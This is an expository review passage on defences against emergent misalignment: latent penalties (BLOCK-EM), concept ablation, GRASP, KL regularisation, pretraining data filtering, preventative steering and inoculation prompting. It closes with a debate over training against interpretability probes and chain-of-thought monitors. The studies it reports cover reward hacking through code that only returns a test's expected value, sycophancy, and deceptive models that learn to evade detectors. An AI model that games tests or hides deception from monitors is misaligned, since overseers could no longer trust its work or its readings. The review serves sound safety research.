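L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. K⁺ contains the latents whose activations rose in the misaligned copy, and K⁻ contains those whose activations fell. zₖ is the activation of latent k in the model being trained, and zₖᵇᵃˢᵉ is its activation on the same text in a frozen copy of the original model. E is the average over the tokens of the training answers, excluding the questions.

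If a latent in K⁺ has the value 0.4 in the original model at some token and fine-tuning raises it to 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25. If it falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero. The rule is reversed for a latent in K⁻, so the fall to 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.09 and the rise gives none. The loss includes the penalty multiplied by λ. At λ = 1,000, a single K⁺ latent that stayed 0.5 above its original value on every token would add 250 to the loss, far more than the model could gain by predicting the answers better. An excess of 0.01 would add only 0.1. In practice, training soon drove the penalty close to zero and kept it there.

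Because the penalty compares each latent with its original value, the model can keep using these features as much as it did before. In principle, it can still write a villain's lines in a story. The main extra computation comes from running the frozen copy on every training example.

It is less obvious why a penalty on answers about finance should change how the model answers questions about anything else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that activations shifted in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. If the two shifts have a common cause, preventing one should limit the other, but their similarity alone does not prove a common cause.

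### Results after one epoch

Each run lasted one epoch, a single pass through 5,900 examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 general prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two other language models graded every answer for severity from 1 to 5, and answers that scored 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

The fine-tuning task was to give incorrect financial advice, so a successful model had to keep doing that while behaving well everywhere else. This is a demanding test of precision because the skill to keep and the disposition to block are so similar. But all the tasks in the study trained the model to do something harmful, so the results provide little evidence about the penalty's drawbacks when teaching a model a useful skill.

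The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 40%. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21%, with hardly any increase in incoherent answers and about as much bad financial advice as before. With λ at 100,000, the rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

Freezing the later layers removed most of this side effect. The penalty is computed from layer 20, so its gradient reaches only the layers up to that point. Layers 21 to 32 learn from the ordinary loss alone and may partly undo the penalty's effect. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze them, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near the level of an unpenalised run even with λ at 50,000. The model still learned to give bad financial advice.

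The same 20 latents also worked outside finance, when the researchers trained models on bad advice about health, careers, law, education and cars, and on code with security flaws. With λ at 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by an average of 93% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the bad-advice tasks fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Latents from the health task also worked on finance. These results are fairly good evidence that not every dataset needs its own list of latents, at least among datasets built in much the same way. Repeating the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, also greatly reduced misalignment. A larger set of 42 latents reduced misalignment further on the 8-billion-parameter model, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu give inconsistent figures for the reduction, ranging from 95%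 to 98%.

Several control experiments suggest that the choice of latents is responsible for the effect:

- Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment at all.
- Penalising the 20 that shifted most, without the steering tests, reduced it only partly.
- Randomly swapping latents between K⁺ and K⁻ weakened the effect, as did using only one of the two groups.

The number of blocked latents also mattered. Misalignment dropped sharply once about 13 were blocked, but blocking only the three added just before the drop did little. So the "few features" behind emergent misalignment seem to be a group of a dozen or more that can partly substitute for one another. This fits with the steering results, since strongly amplifying one feature can be enough to cause misalignment, but blocking one still lets training strengthen the others.

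Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other defences: KL regularisation, which penalises any change in the model's predictions; preventative steering; inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts; and steering the finished model. Averaged over the six tasks, BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than any of the others at the same performance on the bad-advice task. However, Ustaomeroglu and Qu were testing their own method, and they did not compare it with concept ablation fine-tuning or the simple option of mixing good examples into the training data.

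The results also depend on the test prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless and honest answers. The models passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment but occasionally misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure-code data. BLOCK-EM is a different treatment, but 29 general prompts would be unlikely to reveal a similar problem. A single epoch of training is also a short test, and when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned.

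### Removing a direction instead of penalising it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more drastic treatment of the same problem. The developer identifies a direction in the activations that corresponds to the unwanted concept and deletes it while fine-tuning takes place. For a direction φ of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with

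h − (φᵀh)φ

which leaves nothing along φ. Making the concept more active can no longer improve the model's predictions through that direction, so gradient descent has no reason to strengthen it there. BLOCK-EM leaves the direction in place and charges the model for using it more.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the original model may need the direction for legitimate work, which deleting it would disrupt. A model that checks code for security flaws, for example, may have to represent what an attacker wants. This objection applies less to BLOCK-EM because it penalises only activity above the original level.

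Their other objection is that concept ablation requires someone to name the unwanted concept in advance, and emergent misalignment surprised even the people who discovered it. This objection is harder to answer for BLOCK-EM, which does not need a name for the concept but does need a misaligned copy of the model and prompts that reveal the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues made some progress by looking only at activations on the fine-tuning data, without any prompts about misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 latents whose activations rose most, but someone would have to work out which of the 100 were harmful.

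Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP that does without labels. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This component is a pair of directions, v, which the matrix reads from its input, and u, which it writes to its output. They then throw the fine-tuned model away and start again, removing that component from every gradient g:

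g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term in angle brackets measures how much of g lies along uvᵀ. Fine-tuning cannot change the original weights' component along uvᵀ.

The method assumes that the unwanted persona is the same in every example while the task varies. Insecure code, for instance, contains many unrelated kinds of flaw but only one malicious persona. The persona's contributions add up in one direction, while the task's are spread over many. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under this and related assumptions, the largest component is approximately the persona. If the task is narrow and repetitive, the largest component could equally be the task, and they advise developers to inspect the component before removing it.

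In a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment to about a fifth. Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. GRASP more than halved this shift, so the approach can also reduce changes less extreme than overt misalignment.

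### Staying close to the original model

KL regularisation requires no knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add it to the fine-tuning loss:

L = L_CE(θ) + λ_KL · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

L_CE is the ordinary loss, θ is the model under training and θ₀ is the original model. The last term compares the two models' predictions for each next token in the training data and grows as those predictions differ more. A developer who fine-tunes with LoRA can get the original model's predictions by switching off the added matrices, so the method uses very little extra memory.

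Kaczér and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with four sets of harmful training data. Each figure comes from a single run:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, ordinary training | The same, with KL | Misaligned answers within the trained field, ordinary training | The same, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
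| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL penalty removed at least 90% of the emergent misalignment in every case, but the model also learned less of what the data was meant to teach. That loss matters little when the data teaches bad legal advice. To test whether the penalty also hinders useful learning, Kaczér and colleagues built algebra exercises in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ swap meanings. The model scored 30–38% on these exercises after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 0–1% with the penalty.

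That task was designed to contradict what the model already knows. On questions in Faroese, a more realistic test of new knowledge, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. In a reinforcement-learning test on school maths with a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%. It remains unclear how much the penalty would reduce performance on ordinary commercial tasks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw a similar weakness in their experiments, where KL regularisation generally reduced performance on the fine-tuning task more than BLOCK-EM did for the same reduction in misalignment.

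Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the model's original and current activations at every fifth layer, without singling out particular features. At the strength they chose, the penalty had almost no effect. After training on legal advice, misalignment was 27% with the penalty and 25% without it. This result and the failure of the random latents in BLOCK-EM suggest that a representation penalty is useful only if it applies to the right features.

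### Simpler remedies and larger models

Kaczér and colleagues preferred a method that does not use the model's internal representations. They mixed in harmless question-and-answer pairs, equal to 5% of the training data, choosing pairs that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, and the model still learned the narrow task. However, 11–15% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 2% or less under KL regularisation.

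Stopping training earlier may be simpler still. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports frequent checks on models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B, as they learned to write insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had acquired an average of 93% of the coding skill, and at least 75%, by the last check before misalignment appeared. Stopping at that point avoids most of the problem without a sparse autoencoder or an extra loss term, but the developer has to know which misbehaviour to test for. Early stopping also doesn't help when the last part of the skill is essential.

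Emergent misalignment also affects models far larger than the three on which Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested BLOCK-EM, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 less aligned. To use BLOCK-EM on one of these models, a developer would need a sparse autoencoder for it and would have to repeat the search for latents, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did for each of theirs.

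## The case for removing the training pressure that builds the structure

A penalty such as BLOCK-EM's suppresses features that the training data still rewards, and the BERT network trained with an attention penalty learned another way to lower its loss. An alternative is to remove the reward for the unwanted features, so that no penalty is needed.

The simplest way to remove the training pressure is to leave the text that creates it out of the training data. When the developer needs to keep that text, preventative steering and inoculation prompting are meant to let the model fit the examples without making a bad trait its default.

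### Filtering the training data

If a paper about making a virus more transmissible is left out of the training data, training doesn't reward the model for learning what the paper contains. To find and remove such papers, the developer needs a classifier that can process hundreds of millions of documents using little compute. The classifier's recall is the share of dangerous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous. A stricter classifier usually has higher recall and lower precision.

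O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology related to weapons and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Their full filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword blocklist.** A larger language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The final list has 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web text, stay in the training data without further checks.
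2. **Classifier.** A small language model reads the remaining documents in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk is dangerous. The filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, so a suspicion of about 1% is enough.

Nearly all the classifier's labelled examples were scientific papers, which are quite unlike most web text, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

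The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that contains at least two blocklisted terms. It discarded 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million. The blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% in testing. The low precision is unsurprising, since the list includes "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which appear in plenty of harmless writing.

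Neither figure is a good estimate of how the blocklist performs on the web. The blocklist had already flagged the web documents in the test, so they could not show what it misses, and every harmless one counted as an error. On scientific papers and their rewritten versions alone, precision was 58% and recall was again 98%. The recall figure is therefore weak evidence of how much dangerous material the blocklist misses in ordinary web text. The classifier's results give a better idea of how many harmless documents the blocklist flags. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the web documents. The classifier evidently scored about nine in ten of the blocklisted documents as more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

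They trained models with different combinations of the two filters. The second column below refers to the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, which contained much more scientific text:

| Filter on web text | Filter on final training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
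| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the next column, the researchers never show the model the options side by side, and they take the option it assigns the highest probability as its answer. Every filtered model scored close to 25% on that test.

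Although the blocklist alone discarded a lot of harmless text, it removed little more hazardous knowledge than the two stages together. It also did not lower scores on the general tests by much. Most of the variation in the last column comes from a single reading-comprehension test and may be noise. However, O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

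### Choosing a threshold, and what developers disclose

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same approach on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and varied the classifier's threshold. At the threshold they preferred, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this cut the model's above-chance accuracy by a third. Performance on science, general knowledge, prose, code and maths did not drop significantly. More aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

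Anthropic describes the model's size only as "medium", and the model knew little about the subject to begin with. The 2.9-point fall is therefore a modest demonstration, and a more capable model would have more knowledge to lose.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust classifier scores. Chen, Tucker and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier on these documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they added it as a second step after the small classifier. Filtering real training data with this combination slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge, while filtering with the small classifier alone reduced it. The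 researchers suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

Developers disclose little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Anthropic's public summary of Claude Opus 4.7 describes "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". An outsider cannot tell from this description whether the company removed text about weapons.

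### Where filtering falls short

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model with access to a search engine could therefore make up for much of what the filter removed. They prevented this by adding circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. A company that runs its own model could even benefit from the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

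Filtering also seems to work better for preventing a model from learning knowledge than for preventing dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered data. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, but not of facts about virology, which are specific and come from a small share of documents. They offer this hypothesis to reconcile the conflicting results and did not test it directly.

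Chen, Tucker and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest removing research papers from the pretraining data if they describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or sabotage their work. They did not test this, but some bad dispositions could plausibly come from pretraining. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* discusses Claude 4 models that misbehaved in tests where they used software tools on their own. Anthropic had suspected that rewards in later training encouraged the misbehaviour. It now attributes most of the problem to the pretrained model, and says that later training, which was mainly ordinary chat, failed to correct it. If that is right, removing bad incentives from fine-tuning would not have been enough.

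### Supplying the trait during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data can contain bad examples that a developer cannot simply drop, because they also teach something useful. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering for this case in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination, the tendency to make up facts. They find it by comparing the model's average activations in answers that show the trait with those in answers that do not. During fine-tuning, they add the vector v to the activations h,

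h ← h + c·v

where the coefficient c sets the strength. After training, they stop adding it.

Adding a trait with a steering vector during training can keep the weights from learning it, as a simplified case shows. Let a be the amount of the trait that the weights produce by themselves and c the amount that the vector adds, and suppose that the training answers are most probable when the total is 4. If the loss is (a + c − 4)², its gradient with respect to a is 2(a + c − 4). Suppose the original model has a = 1. Without steering, c = 0 and the gradient is −6, so training raises a until it reaches 4. With c = 3, the total is already 4 and the gradient is zero, so training leaves a unchanged. When the developer removes the vector, the total returns to 1.

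The steering strength has to be right. With c = 2, training would still raise a to 2, and with c = 5, it would push a down to −1, below where it started. A real network can also fit the data in ways that don't involve v, and steering does not remove the incentive to learn those.

In the original experiments, preventative steering suppressed the traits that harmful fine-tuning data would otherwise have produced, and it largely preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) then tried it on a more ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. The model's earlier training supports neither new facts nor invented ones, so learning new facts could make it more likely to state things it has no basis for.

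Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Chen and Arditi compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting the hallucination vector from the finished model reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also lowered general accuracy. With preventative steering, the model scored 79% on the new facts and kept its general accuracy. Chen and Arditi describe the side effects as minor, but a developer whose whole aim was to teach those facts might not consider a 14-point loss minor.

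Preventative steering also lowered trait scores when the training data would not have produced the trait. After training on sound medical answers with preventative steering, the model's sycophancy and hallucination scores dropped from their original levels to about zero. This is expected from the simplified case, because the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires and the weights learn to offset it. The drop may not be an improvement, because MMLU does not measure whether the model had also begun to reject valid corrections.

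### Side effects on refusal

General accuracy may also fail to reveal changes in safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. The attack success rate below is the share of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, that a model complied with.

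| Model | Trait trained and steered | Trait score with c = 3 | Attack success without steering | Attack success with c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
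| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Without steering, the fine-tuned models had trait scores of 89–100%, compared with 4–34% for the original models. Even the strongest steering therefore left most of the trait in place in every case except sycophancy in Llama. This effect is much weaker than the one Chen and Arditi found. One reason may be that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer of each model, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. The training data also differed.

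Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change had happened by a strength of 1.25, when the trait scores were still above 96%. General accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength increased. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have missed a drop in attack success of up to 85 points.

That drop was an improvement, and the training data may explain it. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data had apparently badly damaged refusal. Tang and colleagues think steering may largely have counteracted this damage. Perhaps the hallucination vector also carries a general willingness to answer anything, so adding it during training relieved the pressure to learn that willingness too.

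The improvement was uneven. On XSTest, another set of unsafe prompts, the two Qwen models steered against hallucination still complied with about 25–43% of prompts. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction varied by test. In the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, while results on HarmBench did not change and those on a third test, StrongREJECT, improved slightly.

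Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once and give no confidence intervals, so the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama could easily be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the falls of 39 to 85 points on the hallucination data, which appeared in all three models. The audit is therefore fairly good evidence that preventative steering can affect more than its target, but weak evidence about whether it makes a given model less safe.

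### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction in place of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to each training prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed the same idea independently and published it under the same main title. An assistant that simply follows instructions would write the same answers, so the added instruction gives the examples an innocent explanation, as the teaching context did for Betley and colleagues' insecure code. The model can then fit the data with less change to its default behaviour.

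Wichers and colleagues tested this on reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the intended task. They trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2 on Python problems with one test case each. Every training solution cheated by returning the test's expected value. The inoculation prompts were instructions to cheat this way, such as a request for code that worked only on the given test. Afterwards, they gave the model new problems without the instruction and checked its code against the visible test and two hidden ones.

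All four inoculation prompts led to less cheating and more correct solutions than training without them. With two of the four, the model solved more problems than it had before fine-tuning, even though every solution it trained on was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned from those examples to follow instructions and write valid Python. When half of the training solutions were correct, all four prompts produced a model better than the original.

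The researchers tested whether any instruction that is present in training and removed afterwards would have this effect. They tried four unrelated ones, such as a request not to write in C#, and these worked much worse than inoculation. Leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for proper solutions only at test time was also less effective.

The method also reduced other unwanted behaviours. Llama 3 8B learned a weaker false link between restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and high ratings, and Qwen2, when trained on hostile Reddit replies, became less abusive than it did without the method. Sycophancy was harder to control. Wichers and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on maths conversations in which the user was always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less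 effective.

### Does the prompt really remove the pressure?

If inoculation works by removing pressure, the prompts that most strongly bring out the bad behaviour before training should work best, because they leave the model the least to learn. In four cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. They recommend choosing prompts on this basis.

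The main experiment fits the explanation less well. None of the inoculation prompts made Qwen2 cheat before fine-tuning, yet they worked. Wichers and colleagues attribute the lack of cheating to the base model's inability to follow instructions. The model may have learned to follow them early in fine-tuning, and the prompts would then have had their intended effect, but the results do not establish this. In Mixtral, a model with about 47 billion parameters, showing an example of cheating in the prompt also failed to elicit cheating but worked well as an inoculation, so something besides the initial response to the prompt must matter.

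Simple prompts may also be too weak for harder cases. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes attempts to inoculate against a dataset of more realistic reward hacks, which had caused deeper misalignment than the usual training sets. None of the simple prompts cleanly reduced the misalignment. The only prompt that eventually worked drew heavily on the one used to generate the data, and a developer who finds reward hacks that arose naturally would have no such prompt to copy.

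A model may also learn to misbehave only when something in the prompt resembles the instruction it saw in training. The structure has then formed but stays inactive without such a cue. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which reduced emergent misalignment on standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* found that GPT-4.1, trained the same way, still gave misaligned answers under several system prompts (general instructions placed before a conversation). One of these prompts was benign, so the trigger need not be an explicit request for bad behaviour.

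Wichers and colleagues saw a related effect in two of the six models they tested, which became more willing to misbehave when asked. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to code. They suggest adding examples of refusal to the training data. In preliminary tests, inoculation against reward hacking and abuse also seemed to weaken as training went on. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy written answers. They left reinforcement learning, in which a model discovers reward hacks on its own, to later work.

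Preventative steering may be less prone to hidden triggers than inoculation. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, a post on LessWrong, tested both methods by putting the inoculation prompt back at test time. Under that prompt, the steered model was less sycophantic than the inoculated one, although the prompt also affected its ability at the task. A plausible reason is that an ordinary user can type the words that inoculation ties to the trait but cannot supply the activation vector used in steering.

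## The case against training on what interpretability tools read

BLOCK-EM adds a penalty on chosen SAE latents to the training loss, so the model is trained on a reading of its internals. A developer could instead save such a reading for testing the finished model. The "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o, for example, tracked misalignment closely enough to make it a promising warning sign. Some alignment researchers argue that training on a reading makes it useless as a warning sign, and that it is more valuable for testing than for training.

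Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Making bad thoughts harder to detect would be a serious problem because, as he argues earlier in the list, developers can calculate a loss on a model's outputs but have no general way to give the model a chosen inner property or to verify that it has one. A model that is deliberately misleading developers could still produce good outputs, and reading its internals might reveal the deception.

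In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on what a tool detects in that process. He argues for this rule because developers need the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving.

### A worse model or a worse test

This objection combines two claims. The first is that training on a tool's reading teaches the model to hide a bad disposition instead of losing it. The second is that once training has pushed a reading down, a low reading is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The second claim can be true even when the first is mostly false.

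Suppose that 20 of every 100 training runs would produce a deceptive model, and that a probe flags 18 of those 20 and none of the honest ones. A developer who uses the probe only to test models, and discards those it flags, keeps 82, of which two (2.4%) are deceptive. Now suppose that training against the probe instead makes 15 of the 20 honest and leaves the other five deceptive but unflagged. All 100 models then pass the test, and 5% of them are deceptive.

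Training would be the better choice if, for example, it made 19 of the 20 deceptive models honest, because only 1% of all the models would then be deceptive. The comparison depends on how often training removes the disposition to deceive and how often a probe kept out of training would have caught it. Nobody knows either figure for a frontier model.

Testing is also expensive, because the developer in this example throws away 18 models without repairing any. Yudkowsky is pessimistic too, because he thinks knowing that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a more capable one that isn't.

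### Keeping a reading out of training

Mowshowitz thinks the hard part of following this rule is avoiding indirect pressure. If a monitor exposes a loophole in a training task and the developer fixes it, the next model trains on a task that the monitor helped to shape and that still contains the loopholes the monitor missed. OpenAI raised this possibility in its research on monitoring the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, but had not found evidence of the effect.

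Such indirect pressure is probably much weaker than a penalty in the loss, which applies at every training step. In the example above, discarding the flagged models leaves 82 of 100, which is less than a third of a bit of selection (one bit means keeping half of the candidates). But a developer who keeps adjusting the training recipe until the probe no longer flags the model is also training against the probe, though more slowly.

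Companies have already tried to apply the rule to the chain of thought. OpenAI advised against putting strong optimisation pressure on it, and a January 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training it to "look nice", all else being equal. But developers can break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A company that wanted to reserve internal readings for testing would need to keep them separate from training just as carefully.

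A reading can be wrong even if nobody has trained on it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that people see not training on the chain of thought as a panacea. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of the chain of thought.

### Can training change what the tool reads?

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes calls the argument "100% right" for language models and says that training them on internal readings in any straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. He allows an exception for tools so good that no problematic thought could escape detection, but thinks such tools are unlikely. He defends the practice for a different kind of system, in which the training signal cannot directly change the representation that the tool reads.

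The condition is easiest to see in the gradient. Let h be the activations that a detector reads, d its score and θ the model's parameters. If the developer adds λd to the loss, the gradient gains the term

λ · (∂d/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The first factor after λ gives the effect of the activations on the score, and the second gives the effect of the parameters on the activations. Training can therefore lower the score by changing the activations directly, whether or not the behaviour also changes. Byrnes's argument applies to any detector, whether it is a linear probe or a team of researchers who pause the model, study its activations for a week and score them for scheming.

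Byrnes's model for a safer arrangement is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to activity inside its learned model of the world. In his simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. If b is a list of numbers that represents a thought or plan, desire assigns it the value

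V = w · b

where w is a set of learned weights. Rewards change w, while errors of prediction change b. A person's distress at a friend's suffering can change what the person wants, but it has no direct way to change the belief that the friend is suffering.

Byrnes weakened this claim in a correction on 13 February 2026. If the system's beliefs already include a deceptive plan that happens not to set off the detector, the reward could make the system choose that plan more often, even though it did not create it. He also thinks human social instincts are less reliable than they appear in theory. He still considers the arrangement worth studying because the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs.

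Language models do not have this division, which Byrnes calls a huge difference between them and brains. His argument therefore does not support methods like BLOCK-EM, whose penalty directly changes the representation it measures. One commenter on his post suggested using gradient routing to create the division, so that rewards based on internal readings would update only the parameters responsible for desires, but added that a competitive model may not have such parameters.

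Reinforcement learning partly meets Byrnes's condition. In the simplest version, the update for an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

(r − λd) · ∇ log P(y | x)

where r is the reward for the task. Here d is only a number that makes the update larger or smaller, and the gradient does not pass through the detector. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a post on LessWrong, treats this as an important difference from a penalty in the loss, but not as a guarantee. Any answer that scores well becomes more likely, including a deceptive one that reads clean.

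Experiments have not settled the matter. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training against a deception detector sometimes produces an honest model and sometimes produces one that still deceives but no longer triggers the detector.

### Designing models through their internals

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to go much further. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using these tools throughout training to see what each example would teach a model and to choose which lessons it learns. For example, ordinary training on many texts that solve maths problems in the voice of a pirate improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire splits the gradient into parts that correspond to SAE latents, which have labels such as pirate speech, so that a developer could keep the maths and leave out the voice. In the longer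 term, another language model might make these choices by following a written constitution.

Goodfire agrees with the critics that a simple penalty on a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. It also says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the voice another way. It looks instead for methods that do not work against backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradients. In one project on hallucination, it rewarded the model using a probe that ran on a frozen copy of the model. The score then depends on what the trained model writes, but not on its activations. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is a company's account of its own method, and hallucination may be an easy case because a model can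 usually avoid it by saying it doesn't know.

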